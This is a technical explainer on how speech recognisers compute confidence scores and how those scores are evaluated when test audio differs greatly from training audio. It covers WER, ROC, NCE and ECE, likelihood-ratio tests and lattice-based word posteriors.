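# Confidence measures for speech recognisers when test conditions differ greatly from training

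## What a speech recogniser outputs and what mismatch does to it

An automatic speech recogniser converts speech into written text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports error rates for good systems of around 2% on English audiobooks and as high as 25.5% on four people talking at a dinner party. In both cases the output is a string of ordinary words, and nothing in it marks the wrong ones.

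A confidence measure is a number that software computes for a speech recogniser's output without access to a correct transcript. A high value should mean that the output is probably correct. Hazen (2003), in *Noise Robustness and Confidence Scoring*, describes how a spoken weather service could use one. The service answers at once if every word scores well, asks "Did you say Boston?" about a doubtful word, and asks the user to rephrase when a score falls too low.

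Confidence measures are most needed when a recording differs strongly from the recogniser's training audio. Gross mismatch means a difference large enough to multiply the error rate several times. The recogniser may then still produce a usable transcript, or it may fail completely, and a confidence measure should distinguish these outcomes.

### From sound to words

Most recognisers start by cutting the audio into frames, short overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds. A new frame begins every 10 milliseconds, so one second of sound gives 100 frames, and an average word in conversation spans about 25 frames. For each frame the software measures the energy in several dozen frequency bands, and a neural network takes these measurements as input instead of the raw sound wave.

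The hybrid recogniser, which overtook earlier systems around 2012, has several components. One is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which represents each speech sound as a short chain of states, with probabilities for staying in each state or moving on. This lets it handle differences in speaking speed, because a drawn-out vowel occupies the same states for more frames. Another component, a deep neural network, scores how well each state fits each frame. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that most systems of the time did this with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the typical sound of each state statistically, and that deep neural networks did it better, sometimes by a large margin. In a typical specification, from *Interpreting DNN Output Layer Activations* (Mitra and Franco, 2018), the network takes each frame together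 with eight neighbours on either side and scores 3,125 HMM states, each one a portion of a speech sound in the context of particular neighbouring sounds.

A separate language model, trained on text, supplies the probability that one word follows others. It would rank "turn the heating down" above "turn the heat in town". A search then scores possible word sequences by combining the scores from the network, the HMM and the language model. It drops poor candidates along the way and outputs the best sequence, called the hypothesis. The search can also keep other high-scoring sequences in a lattice, a compact graph of competing words, which later proved useful for confidence scoring. This design is complex. According to *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014), training runs in several stages, and an older Gaussian system has to label every frame with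 a state before the network can start to learn.

An end-to-end recogniser replaces all of this with one network that goes from frames to text. The best-known example is Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet and released in 2022 (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio, or 3,000 frames, at a time. Its encoder condenses the frames into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Its decoder then produces the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one (an English word averages about 1.3 tokens). At each step the decoder uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already produced to score every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Special tokens before the text give the language and the task, or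 mark the segment as containing no speech.

The decoder is in effect a language model with access to audio. It has learnt which words usually follow which, so it can produce fluent sentences even when the audio gives it little information. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that lattices are also hard to build because each token depends on all the preceding text, so two partial transcripts cannot easily merge into one path of a graph.

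Two other common end-to-end designs are connectionist temporal classification (CTC) and the transducer. A CTC network outputs one symbol per frame, either a piece of text or a "blank". A simple rule then merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so h-h-e-l-blank-l-o becomes "hello". A transducer works similarly but adds a small network that takes in the tokens produced so far. Both can transcribe speech while the person is still talking.

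### Activations, posteriors and entropy

Hybrid and end-to-end recognisers finish with the same arithmetic. The last layer of the network gives one raw number for each class, where a class is an HMM state in a hybrid and a token in Whisper. This raw number is the activation, or logit. The softmax function turns the activations x into positive numbers p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

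The posterior pᵢ of class i is the probability that the model gives to that class after processing the audio. For an end-to-end recogniser, the posterior of the output token is called its softmax score, and it is the simplest confidence measure. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, summarises the whole distribution in one number. It is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly across the classes.

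Suppose a network had only three classes, the sounds "s", "f" and "th". Two frames might give these values, rounded to two decimals:

| Frame | Activations | Posteriors | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5, 2, 1 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Muddled | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |

"S" wins both times, and the hypothesis would be the same. The posterior and the entropy differ a good deal, though, and with three classes entropy cannot exceed 1.10. (With Mitra and Franco's 3,125 states the ceiling is 8.05.)

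Softmax also discards the overall level of the activations, so activations of 15, 12 and 11 give exactly the same posteriors as 5, 2 and 1. That level may carry information about how familiar a sound is, so some confidence measures use the activations directly.

The outputs to which a model assigns a posterior of 0.94 are not necessarily right 94% of the time. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, describe end-to-end recognisers as usually overconfident.

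### Counting the errors

To find out how good a transcript really is, researchers compare it with a reference transcript, a human-made record of what the speaker said. A program aligns the two and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference. A case from Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, who ran 20 recognisers on unfamiliar kinds of audio, has two of the three error types:

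| Spoken | hungry | action | – | hippos | fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | humm | reaction | in | hippos | fruit |
| Error | substitution | substitution | insertion | none | none |

Three errors over four spoken words give a WER of 75%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but do not add to the number of spoken words. In a legal recording from the same study, the speaker said "it can't be done" and the recogniser output "I'm going to start with the first one". With the contractions written out, the recogniser output nine words for the five spoken, and none match. This gives five substitutions and four insertions, or nine errors over five words, a WER of 180%.

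WER counts a wrong name and a wrong "the" equally. It also depends on how researchers format the text before counting errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising contractions and similar details cut the measured WER by up to half on some datasets, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable. For Chinese and Japanese, researchers usually report the character error rate instead.

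### Where a score can attach

A confidence score can apply to a frame, a token, a word or a whole utterance (a stretch of speech, typically a sentence or so). Hybrid systems naturally produce scores per frame and end-to-end systems produce them per token, but people mostly want scores for words or for the recording, so the lower-level scores must be combined by some rule. If a word consists of two tokens with softmax scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.70, the minimum 0.50 and the product 0.45. Jia and Van hamme take the mean, which keeps long words from scoring low merely for being long. Li and colleagues take the minimum. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, compare several such rules and give the argument for the minimum, which is that one doubtful token may be reason enough to doubt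 the word.

No rule of this kind can score a deleted word, because the recogniser outputs no token for it, so there is no posterior to use. Jia and Van hamme leave deletions out of their tests for this reason. Excluding deletions can hide many errors. If someone says ten words and the recogniser outputs only three of them, all correctly, every word in the transcript may deserve a high score even though the WER is 70%.

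Transducers often fail by deleting words. *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio* (2020) traces their poor results on unfamiliar audio to a tendency to output blanks where there should be words, and *SegAug* (2025) still lists high deletion rates as a common problem of the design. A score for the whole utterance can reflect deletions better than scores for individual words. Li and colleagues train a small network to predict whether the entire hypothesis is correct. A missing word makes the hypothesis wrong, so the network may learn the signs of a deletion.

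### Kinds of mismatch

Background noise is the most obvious way for test audio to differ from training audio. Engineers measure it by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the speech relative to the noise in decibels; at 0 dB the two are equally strong. Reverberation, the smearing of speech by echoes from walls and ceilings, is another difference. The microphone and the channel also matter, since a telephone line removes the higher frequencies and an overloaded microphone flattens the loudest parts of the wave.

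Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, measured many of these effects one at a time. They took recordings of real speech in four languages, altered a single property of the sound and ran seven widely used recognisers, Whisper and Google's Gemini 3 Pro among them. For English the average WERs were:

| Alteration | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Reverberation | 9.5% | 31.9% |
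| Microphone 4 to 16 metres away | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline telephone coding | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Mobile telephone coding | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Clipping of the loudest parts | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The last row is unusual because bursts of noise lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, three or five to a recording, hardly affected read speech but greatly increased errors on conversation. In Japanese and Korean conversation they pushed the character error rate to about 140%. Newer recognisers still make more errors in difficult surroundings. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a test of recognisers for financial voice assistants on British accents, reports an average WER of 6.0% on clean audio, 11.8% with noise and 28.6% when several disturbances occur together.

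Test speakers can also differ from those in the training data. The best of Tay and colleagues' seven recognisers had a WER of 18.2% on English-speaking children, compared with 0.2% for the best on speakers over fifty. Error rates on regional accents of Mandarin ranged from 7.5% to 62.5% depending on the recogniser, which suggests that much of the difference came from the developers' training data.

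Changes in topic and speaking style can raise the error rate as much as changes in the sound. Li and colleagues trained a recogniser on audiobooks and measured word error rates of 2.7% on other audiobooks, 9.4% on TED talks and 28.3% on telephone conversations. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a model that other researchers had tuned on audiobooks. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on audiobooks, but on the same dinner-party recordings the audiobook model reached 65.8% and Whisper 25.5%. Mismatch therefore depends on both a recogniser's training and its input, and the same recording can be badly mismatched for one system and only difficult for another.

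Speech may be in a language the recogniser was barely trained on, or speakers may switch between two languages in one sentence. On Korean mixed with English, error rates in Tay and colleagues' test ranged from 9.4% to 211.7%. A recording may also contain no speech. WER is then undefined because it divides by the number of spoken words, so Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation...*, count inserted words per second instead. Given only strong noise, two recognisers trained on audiobooks produced about one word every two and a half seconds.

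People cope with most kinds of mismatch much better than recognisers do. Human listeners had an error rate of 4.7% on a sample of Tay and colleagues' material, so most of the words could be recovered from the audio.

### Complete failure or usable text

Severe mismatch can raise a recogniser's word error rate (WER) several-fold. The WER of Mitra and Franco's hybrid recogniser rose from 9.2% on the kind of noisy speech it was trained on to 46.9% on speech from real reverberant rooms. Jia and Van hamme's end-to-end recogniser went from 4.6% on audiobooks to 45.8% on crowd-sourced recordings.

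An average near 46% can include some nearly perfect transcripts and others that are worthless. When Tay and colleagues increased the reverberation step by step for one recogniser, the average error rate rose gradually, while the 90th-percentile error rate across recordings rose faster. Mitra and Franco note that under gross mismatch it would be useful to detect which inputs make the system fail completely and which still give reasonable output. They wanted to retrain their recogniser on its own transcripts and needed to exclude the bad ones. People searching an archive or captioning a lecture also need to identify bad transcripts and, like Mitra and Franco, they have no reference transcripts to check against.

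The literature has no agreed word error rate at which a recogniser counts as having failed completely, and no single threshold would suit every use of a transcript. A transcript with half its words wrong may still show that a call was about a refund, but it would be useless as a record of testimony.

Some failures are visible in the text. Anyone who reads "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" will suspect an error. In another home recording from Atwany and colleagues' study, the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper" and the larger version of Whisper output "Thank you." The WER is 100%, but the text gives a reader no reason for doubt, so any warning has to come from the numbers the recogniser computes when producing the text.

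Mitra and Franco expected the activations of the leading classes to be closer together on unfamiliar audio, much as they are in the muddled frame of the three-class example. Softmax does not guarantee this, because its posteriors must add up to one over the classes the network has. A slammed door or a word in an unknown language can therefore still get a posterior of 0.94 for "s".

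## How confidence scores are tested against errors

Researchers test a confidence measure by running the recogniser on speech that has a reference transcript, marking each word of the output as right or wrong, and comparing these marks with the confidence scores. The choices they make in marking and comparing matter much more when the recogniser performs poorly than when it performs well.

### Marking words right or wrong

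The alignment used to calculate the word error rate also determines which of the recogniser's words count as right. A word is right if it is aligned with an identical word in the reference transcript, and substituted and inserted words are wrong. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran regular evaluations of speech recognisers in the 1990s, and many researchers used its scoring program, sclite. The program gives a match a penalty of 0, an insertion or deletion 3 and a substitution 4, and picks the alignment with the lowest total. Transcribers can also enter alternatives, so that "what are" and "what're" both count as right, or mark a mumbled "the" as optional.

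Sometimes several alignments tie for the lowest error total. Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues (2025), in *A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems*, give the example of a speaker who said "some things are worth noting" and a recogniser that output "something worth nothing period". If every error counts as one, eleven alignments tie at five errors. Six of them match the two occurrences of "worth". In the other five, the "worth" in the output is aligned with a different word and counts as a substitution. The WER is 100% either way, but whether "worth" is labelled correct, and so how its confidence score is judged, depends on which alignment the program returns. NIST's error weights would break this tie, giving a total of 17 for the alignments that match "worth" and 19 for the others. Such ties arise where substitutions are next to insertions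 or deletions, so a bad transcript has more ties than a good one.

Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997), in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, used a stricter rule. They counted a hypothesis word as correct only if it overlapped in time with an identical reference word, with each covering more than half of the other. This rule suits retraining a recogniser on the audio aligned with each word, because a correct word at the wrong time would train it on the wrong sounds.

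End-to-end recognisers score tokens rather than whole words, which complicates testing. The word "lovely" may come out as "lov" and "ely" while the reference splits it into "lo", "ve" and "ly". Comparing tokens would then mark both output tokens as wrong although the word is right. Wang, Soltau and colleagues (2021), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for RNN Transducers*, therefore align whole words and label each token right or wrong according to its word.

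Gillick, Ito and Young (1997) point out in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* that the share of output words that are correct is not one minus the WER, because the WER also counts deletions and is divided by the number of words spoken. The two can differ widely under gross mismatch. At a WER of 180%, one minus the WER is −0.8, which cannot be a probability. Weintraub and colleagues nevertheless used one minus the WER to estimate the share of correct words, and some later work does the same.

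### Metrics that depend only on the ranking

A confidence score can be judged on discrimination, which is how well it ranks right words above wrong ones, and on calibration, which is how closely its value matches the observed frequency of right words. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the words scored near 0.8 are right. Not every confidence measure aims at calibration. *Confidence Measures Derived from an Acceptor HMM*, for example, defines confidence more loosely than "the probability that the word is correct", and for such a measure only the ranking is worth testing.

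Ranking metrics start from a threshold. Software accepts the words that score at or above it and rejects the rest. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar engineering, plots the share of right words accepted against the share of wrong words accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

ROC area = P(a random right word scores higher than a random wrong word) + ½ P(they tie)

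An area of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what a coin would achieve.

The precision-recall curve keeps the ROC curve's recall axis, the share of correct words that are accepted, but replaces the other axis with precision, the share of accepted words that are correct. A score with no information has an area equal to the share of correct words, or about 0.95 on a transcript that is 95% correct. Wang and colleagues measured an area of 0.95 for the raw posteriors of a transducer on medical dictation, where the ROC area was only 0.65.

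Wang and colleagues also warn that the ROC area overstates performance. If 50 of 1,000 words are wrong, a threshold that rejects 40 of them and a tenth of the right words looks strong on a ROC curve, yet the rejected words include 95 right ones and only 40 wrong ones. They prefer to treat the wrong words as the target, measuring what share of the rejected words are wrong and what share of the wrong words are rejected. The area under that curve, AUC-NT, was 0.14 for the raw posteriors and 0.61 for a confidence module they trained, while the ordinary precision-recall area rose only from 0.95 to 0.99.

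The equal error rate (EER) corresponds to one point on the ROC curve. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong words accepted equals the share of right words rejected. A lower EER is better, and 50% means the scores separate right words from wrong ones no better than chance.

Any formula that raises or lowers scores without changing their order leaves all these metrics as they were.

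### Normalised cross-entropy

Gillick and colleagues treated each word as the flip of a coin whose chance of landing "right" is the confidence score p. The better the scores, the more probable the flips that occurred. With c = 1 for a right word and 0 for a wrong one, the average log-likelihood over n words is

L = (1/n) Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

L was compared with its value when every word gets the same score, the long-run share of correct words. Any gain over this baseline must come from information about individual words.

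Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) divides the gain by the size of the baseline. For M output words of which m are right, NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy* gives

H = −m log₂(m/M) − (M − m) log₂(1 − m/M)

NCE = [H + Σ log₂ p (right words) + Σ log₂(1 − p) (wrong words)] / H

NCE is 1 for perfect confidence scores and 0 for the constant score m/M, and it has no lower limit. NIST adopted it as its single metric for confidence scores, and sclite prints it whenever a system submits them. By then, evaluation had become a research subject of its own, studied in *Improved estimation, evaluation and applications of confidence measures for speech recognition* (Siu, Gish and Richardson, 1997) and *Evaluation of word confidence for speech recognition systems* (Siu and Gish, 1999). Gillick and colleagues' results convert to an NCE of about 0.17 on telephone conversations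 and 0.29 on read newspaper text.

The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A wrong word with a score of 0.95 adds a penalty of 4.3 bits. A score of 1 would make the penalty infinite, so sclite changes the 1 to 0.9999999, which gives 23 bits. With 80% of words right, a constant score of 1 gives an NCE of −5.4. The NIST tutorial therefore advises developers whose scores are uninformative to keep the scores close to the share of words they expect to be right. At NIST's March 2000 evaluation of recognisers on telephone conversations, AT&T had given every word a confidence of 1, and NIST deleted the company's plots of detection errors.

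NCE is highest when the confidence score equals the true probability that a word is right, but some other plausible measures are not. Weintraub and colleagues proposed a joint score for the recogniser and its confidence measure, in which each right word adds its confidence and each wrong word subtracts it. A word with probability q of being right and confidence p contributes p(2q − 1) on average, so the best choice is p = 1 when q is above one half and p = 0 otherwise. When they replaced their graded scores with a hard threshold, the joint score rose from 0.153 to 0.455, even though the threshold discarded information.

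### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) came to speech recognition from general machine learning. A program sorts the words into bins by score and compares, for each bin B, the average score conf(B) with the share of right words acc(B):

ECE = Σ (|B|/N) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Here |B| is the number of words in the bin and N is the total number of words. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap, max |acc(B) − conf(B)|. Jia and Van hamme stress MCE because most words fall into a few high-score bins, which dominate the weighted average in ECE. For the softmax scores of words in audiobooks, they measured an ECE of 1.7% and an MCE of 17.9%. The drawback of MCE is that a bin with very few words can determine its value.

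ECE also depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, use ten bins of equal width, Li and colleagues use fifty, and Jia and Van hamme let an algorithm choose the number and the boundaries, so the ECE values from these studies are not directly comparable. Huo and colleagues add that because the formula takes absolute values, an overconfident recogniser and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

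Their own experiment shows that calibration can improve a lot while discrimination barely changes. They lowered the scores of suspicious tokens in Whisper's transcripts of very noisy speech, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.086 to 0.036. The equal error rate (EER) fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%, so the scores were almost no better at picking out the errors.

### Two artificial scores

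Suppose one product gives every word a confidence score of 0.95, whatever the audio, and another gives 0.9 to every correctly recognised word and 0.6 to every wrong one. The table compares them on an easy test set, with 95% of words right, and a hard one, with 50% right.

| Metric | Always 0.95, easy | Always 0.95, hard | 0.9 or 0.6, easy | 0.9 or 0.6, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
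| Precision-recall area | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EER | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NCE | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated on the easy set but useless there, because it does not show which words are wrong. On the hard set, H is 1 bit per word. The correct half of the words contribute −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits each, and the wrong half contribute 4.32 bits each. The average is 2.20 bits, so the NCE is 1 − 2.20 = −1.20. The recogniser got worse while the score stayed the same, which is roughly what people fear will happen under gross mismatch.

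The other score ranks words perfectly on both sets, but its ECE on the easy set is worse than that of the constant score. It also fails in practice with a threshold of 0.5, because every word scores above 0.5 and the software rejects nothing. A threshold of 0.75 would remove every error, but finding it requires either some transcribed speech or a score whose values match the probability that a word is correct.

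### Scores for whole recordings

Someone with a thousand recordings may only want to know which transcripts to keep. The natural test is to rank the recordings by confidence, accept the best part and measure the WER of that part:

share accepted = accepted recordings / all recordings

accepted WER = errors in accepted recordings / words spoken in accepted recordings

Plotting the two numbers against each other for every threshold gives a curve that includes deletions and that users can read directly. Li and colleagues give one point on such a curve for TED talks, where 72.1% of all utterances contained at least one error. The figure was 48.5% among the utterances with the highest softmax scores and 25.5% among those that a trained utterance-level module ranked highest. Recent work on recognisers that abstain combines errors and abstentions into a single number, the reliability-aware score.

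The lowest WER the curve can reach depends on the recordings as well as on the confidence score. If half of the recordings have a WER of 10% and the other half 90%, a perfect ranking lowers the average WER from 50% for all recordings to 10% for the accepted half. If every recording has a WER of 50%, no ranking can lower the average.

Correlation is the other common test. For scores s and error rates e, with averages s̄ and ē, Pearson's coefficient is

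r = Σ (s − s̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ (s − s̄)² · Σ (e − ē)²]

A good confidence score should have a correlation close to −1 with the word error rate, or close to 1 with the share of words recognised correctly. Gillick and colleagues averaged confidence and correctness for each speaker and found correlations between 0.82 and 0.89 within each of four collections of speech. They did not pool the collections because the share of correct words ranged from 39% in the hardest to 88% in the easiest, so a score that only separated the collections would have correlated strongly with correctness over all speakers. Mixing clean and noisy recordings in a test can inflate the correlation in the same way.

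*Towards Machines That Know When They Do Not Know* (Hermansky, Burget and colleagues, 2015), a report on a workshop about predicting a neural network's accuracy on unfamiliar speech, lists two further weaknesses of correlation. Replacing a score with its logarithm, for example, changes the correlation but not the ranking. Correlation also gives good and bad outputs equal weight. Suppose ten recordings have WERs of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and a program estimates the first nine exactly but gives the complete failure a WER of 50%. Its r is still 0.85, although it missed the only recording that someone trying to exclude complete failures needed to catch. Hermansky and colleagues conclude that the test must depend on how the scores will be used. Choosing the best of several recognisers only requires identifying good outputs, while other uses require knowing which outputs are bad.

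### What mismatch does to the numbers

Jia and Van hamme computed most of these metrics for the same softmax word scores on audiobooks, which their recogniser knew, and on crowd-sourced recordings, where its WER was ten times as high:

| Metric | Audiobooks | Crowd-sourced recordings |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.931 | 0.792 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.996 | 0.843 |
| NCE | 0.336 | −0.485 |
| ECE | 1.7% | 23.8% |
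| MCE | 17.9% | 47.2% |

All five got worse. The scores still partly ranked correct words above wrong ones, but their values were no longer reliable. An NCE of −0.485 means that one constant score for every word would have been better. The table does not show how much of each change comes from the scores and how much from the larger share of wrong words. That share directly affects precision-recall area, AUC-NT, NCE and ECE, but not ROC area or EER.

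A recogniser's error rate can greatly change how far users can trust the words a threshold accepts, even if the threshold's point on the ROC curve stays the same. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of right words and 20% of wrong ones on every kind of audio. If 95% of the recogniser's output is right, about 1% of the accepted words are wrong. If only half the output is right, about 18% of them are wrong.

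Confidence scores are hard to compare across test sets because some metrics depend on how many errors the recogniser makes. Laptev and Ginsburg tested a softmax-based score on an easier and a harder set of audiobooks. On the harder set, the area under the precision-recall curve fell slightly, from 99.4% to 98.8%, while AUC-NT more than doubled, from 14.6% to 32.4%. The score therefore looks slightly worse by one metric and much better by the other. Errors are easier to find by chance when there are more of them, so part of the rise in AUC-NT does not reflect a better score. *TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration error, describes a similar problem in live systems, where the metric changes when the share of one class drifts, making it hard to tell whether calibration has changed.

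Gillick and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their method could not easily separate the quality of the confidence scores from the error rate of the recogniser. Dividing by H, as NCE does, has not solved this. Wang and colleagues tested their confidence module on eight versions of a recogniser for medical conversations. The module had an NCE of 0.38 and an AUC-NT of 0.77 with the least accurate version, which got 73% of words right, but an NCE of 0.30 and an AUC-NT of 0.58 with the most accurate, which got 83% right. Laptev and Ginsburg add that NCE favours overconfident scores when the WER is low.

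A better recogniser can have a worse EER. Li and colleagues improved theirs by training it on untranscribed recordings that included the telephone speech they tested on, and its WER on that speech fell from 28.3% to 24.2%. The EER of the trained confidence module rose slightly, from 18.6% to 19.0%, and that of an improved module rose from 14.8% to 16.8%. They explain that the EER reflects a single threshold, and the area under the precision-recall curve did increase in both cases. The better recogniser may also have stopped making its most obvious mistakes, leaving errors that are harder to detect. For plain softmax scores, the EER was 21.6% on clean audiobooks and 20.2% on telephone speech, so by this metric alone the scores worked slightly better on telephone speech, where the recogniser made ten times as many errors.

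Researchers compute an EER at a threshold they find on the test set using its reference transcripts, and the areas under ROC and precision-recall curves cover all thresholds. These measures don't test a threshold chosen in advance. A user with unfamiliar audio has no transcripts and must keep whatever threshold worked on familiar speech. Laptev and Ginsburg imitated this situation by setting the threshold on audiobooks so that it rejected about 5% of the correct words, then applying it to recordings containing only strong noise, where every output word is an error. Their four scores for a CTC recogniser rejected between 33% and 40% of the invented words.

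That experiment is also one of the few tests possible when a recogniser fails completely. If no words in the output are correct, the ROC area and the EER are undefined, and so is NCE, because H is zero. ECE can still be computed, but it equals the average score.

Calibration results can look better than a user should expect if the researchers adjusted the scores first. Li and colleagues fitted a mapping from scores to probabilities on a development set, a transcribed sample kept apart from the test, before they computed NCE and ECE. The ECE of softmax scores was then about 6% on both TED talks and telephone calls, against the 23.8% that Jia and Van hamme found without such a step. The recognisers and recordings also differed, so the mapping may not explain the whole gap. But if the development set comes from the new kind of audio, the scores have already been adjusted to the mismatch. The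 two metrics can also disagree after the mapping: on TED talks, a trained module had a better ECE than softmax scores (3.4% against 6.2%) but a worse NCE (0.12 against 0.17).

### Errors that the tests leave out

Because a deleted word has no score, nearly all word-level tests leave out deletions, as Gillick and colleagues did in 1997 and Laptev and Ginsburg did in 2022. A recogniser that outputs only three of ten spoken words, all correct and each scored 0.95, therefore gets an ECE of 0.05. A word-level test can thus give a good result on some of the worst transcripts, especially those from transducers, which tend to delete words.

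Gillick and colleagues treat whether each word is correct as an independent coin flip, an assumption they call somewhat unrealistic. Errors cluster because a burst of noise or a change of language ruins several neighbouring words at once, so ten thousand words of mismatched speech contain less evidence than ten thousand independent words would. A small difference between two confidence measures on such a set may be due to chance, even when a formula that assumes independence gives a tiny margin of error.

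Some researchers also remove the strangest outputs before scoring. Huo and colleagues mixed noise into short sentences at levels down to −18 dB, then excluded what they call obvious hallucinations, identified by a low average log-probability, a high probability of no speech or a low compression ratio. This kept the WER below 100% at every noise level. But log-probability is itself a confidence signal, so it helped to decide which outputs the confidence scores were tested on. A product could run the same filter, and the results would then describe the filter and the score together. They do not show how the score alone would have rated the worst transcripts.

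## Likelihood ratios and word posteriors, 1990s to 2005

A recogniser of the 1990s scored each candidate transcript W by multiplying two numbers: the probability that its acoustic models gave to the audio X if W had been spoken, and the language model's probability for W. The product is a poor confidence measure because it also depends on the audio. Every extra frame multiplies in another factor, and an unusual voice lowers the score of the right transcript along with the wrong ones. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

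P(W | X) = P(X | W) P(W) / P(X)

A recogniser searching for the best transcript can leave out P(X), the overall probability of the audio, because it is the same for every candidate. Williams and Renals (1997) explain in *Confidence Measures for Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition* that the resulting score ranks the candidates for one stretch of audio but cannot be compared across utterances. The confidence measures of this period differ mainly in how they replace P(X).

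### Testing a word against "something else"

Utterance verification treats the problem as a statistical test. Under hypothesis H0 the speaker said the word that the recogniser output, and under H1 the audio contains something else. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log LR = log P(X | H0) − log P(X | H1)

The Neyman-Pearson lemma proves that no test that rejects the same share of correct words catches more wrong ones than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The lemma assumes that both probabilities in the ratio are exact, but speech models only approximate them, and do so less accurately on unfamiliar audio.

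The alternative hypothesis, that the speaker said something else, needs its own model, called a filler or garbage model. Keyword spotting uses the same kind of model, because a program that searches running speech for a few chosen words must also model the speech between them. A filler can be a single Gaussian mixture trained on all kinds of speech, or an all-phone model, in which any speech sound (phone) may follow any other.

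Suppose a speaker says "yeah" and the recogniser outputs "yes". The table gives invented log-likelihoods, averaged over the frames of each phone.

| Phone | Frames | Model of "yes" | All-phone model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 4 | −58 | −58 | 0 |
| e | 8 | −62 | −61 | −1 |
| s | 12 | −66 | −63 | −3 |

The average difference over the 24 frames is −1.83. Giving each phone equal weight instead reduces the influence of the long final phone, and the average becomes −1.33. An all-phone model built from the recogniser's own phone models always includes the sequence y-e-s, so the log ratio cannot rise above zero. A score of zero means that no other phone sequence fits better.

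Weintraub and colleagues tested the likelihood ratio on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, averaging it over frames and over phones, with a Gaussian mixture as the filler. Labelling every word correct would have misjudged 48.9% of the words. The likelihood ratio misjudged 36.6% when averaged over frames and 36.2% when averaged over phones, about a quarter fewer in both cases.

Other researchers trained models specifically for the likelihood ratio test. Yao's *Utterance Verification in Large Vocabulary Spoken Language Understanding System* (1998) used calls to an automated AT&T telephone service, in which callers strayed from the expected topics, hesitated and phoned from noisy places. After the recogniser had produced its words, a second program scored each one with "target" models of correctly recognised speech and "alternative" models of misrecognised speech. Ordinary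 training fits each model to its own examples and does not directly optimise the ratio, so Yao adjusted both sets together to push the ratios of right and wrong words further apart. The drawback under mismatch is that the alternative models are trained on errors from the training calls, and a new kind of noise may cause errors that resemble neither set.

### Word posteriors from competing transcripts

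The recogniser's own runner-up transcripts can take the place of a filler model. In theory P(X) is a sum over every possible word sequence H:

P(X) = Σ P(X | H) P(H)

No program can compute this sum in full, but a few likely sequences contribute most of it. Researchers took them from an N-best list, which contains the N highest-scoring transcripts, or from a lattice. Suppose a lattice for the command "turn the heating down" contains four paths, with invented log scores that already combine the acoustic and language models:

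| Path | Log score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| turn the heating down | −100 | 0.610 |
| turn the heat in town | −101 | 0.225 |
| turn the heating town | −102 | 0.083 |
| turn a heating down | −102 | 0.083 |

The path posteriors are the softmax of the four log scores. A word's posterior is the sum of the posteriors of all paths that contain it. "Heating" gets 0.610 + 0.083 + 0.083, or about 0.78, and "down" gets 0.69.

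In a real lattice the same word occurs many times with slightly different start and end times, and a program must decide which copies belong together. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000), in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, worked with lattices that had on average 1,350 links for every spoken word. Their program first merges overlapping copies of the same word. It then groups different words that compete for the same place, until all the groups form a single row. They called the result a confusion network. For the example it would be:

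| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | turn 1.00 | the 0.92 | heating 0.78 | no word 0.78 | down 0.69 |
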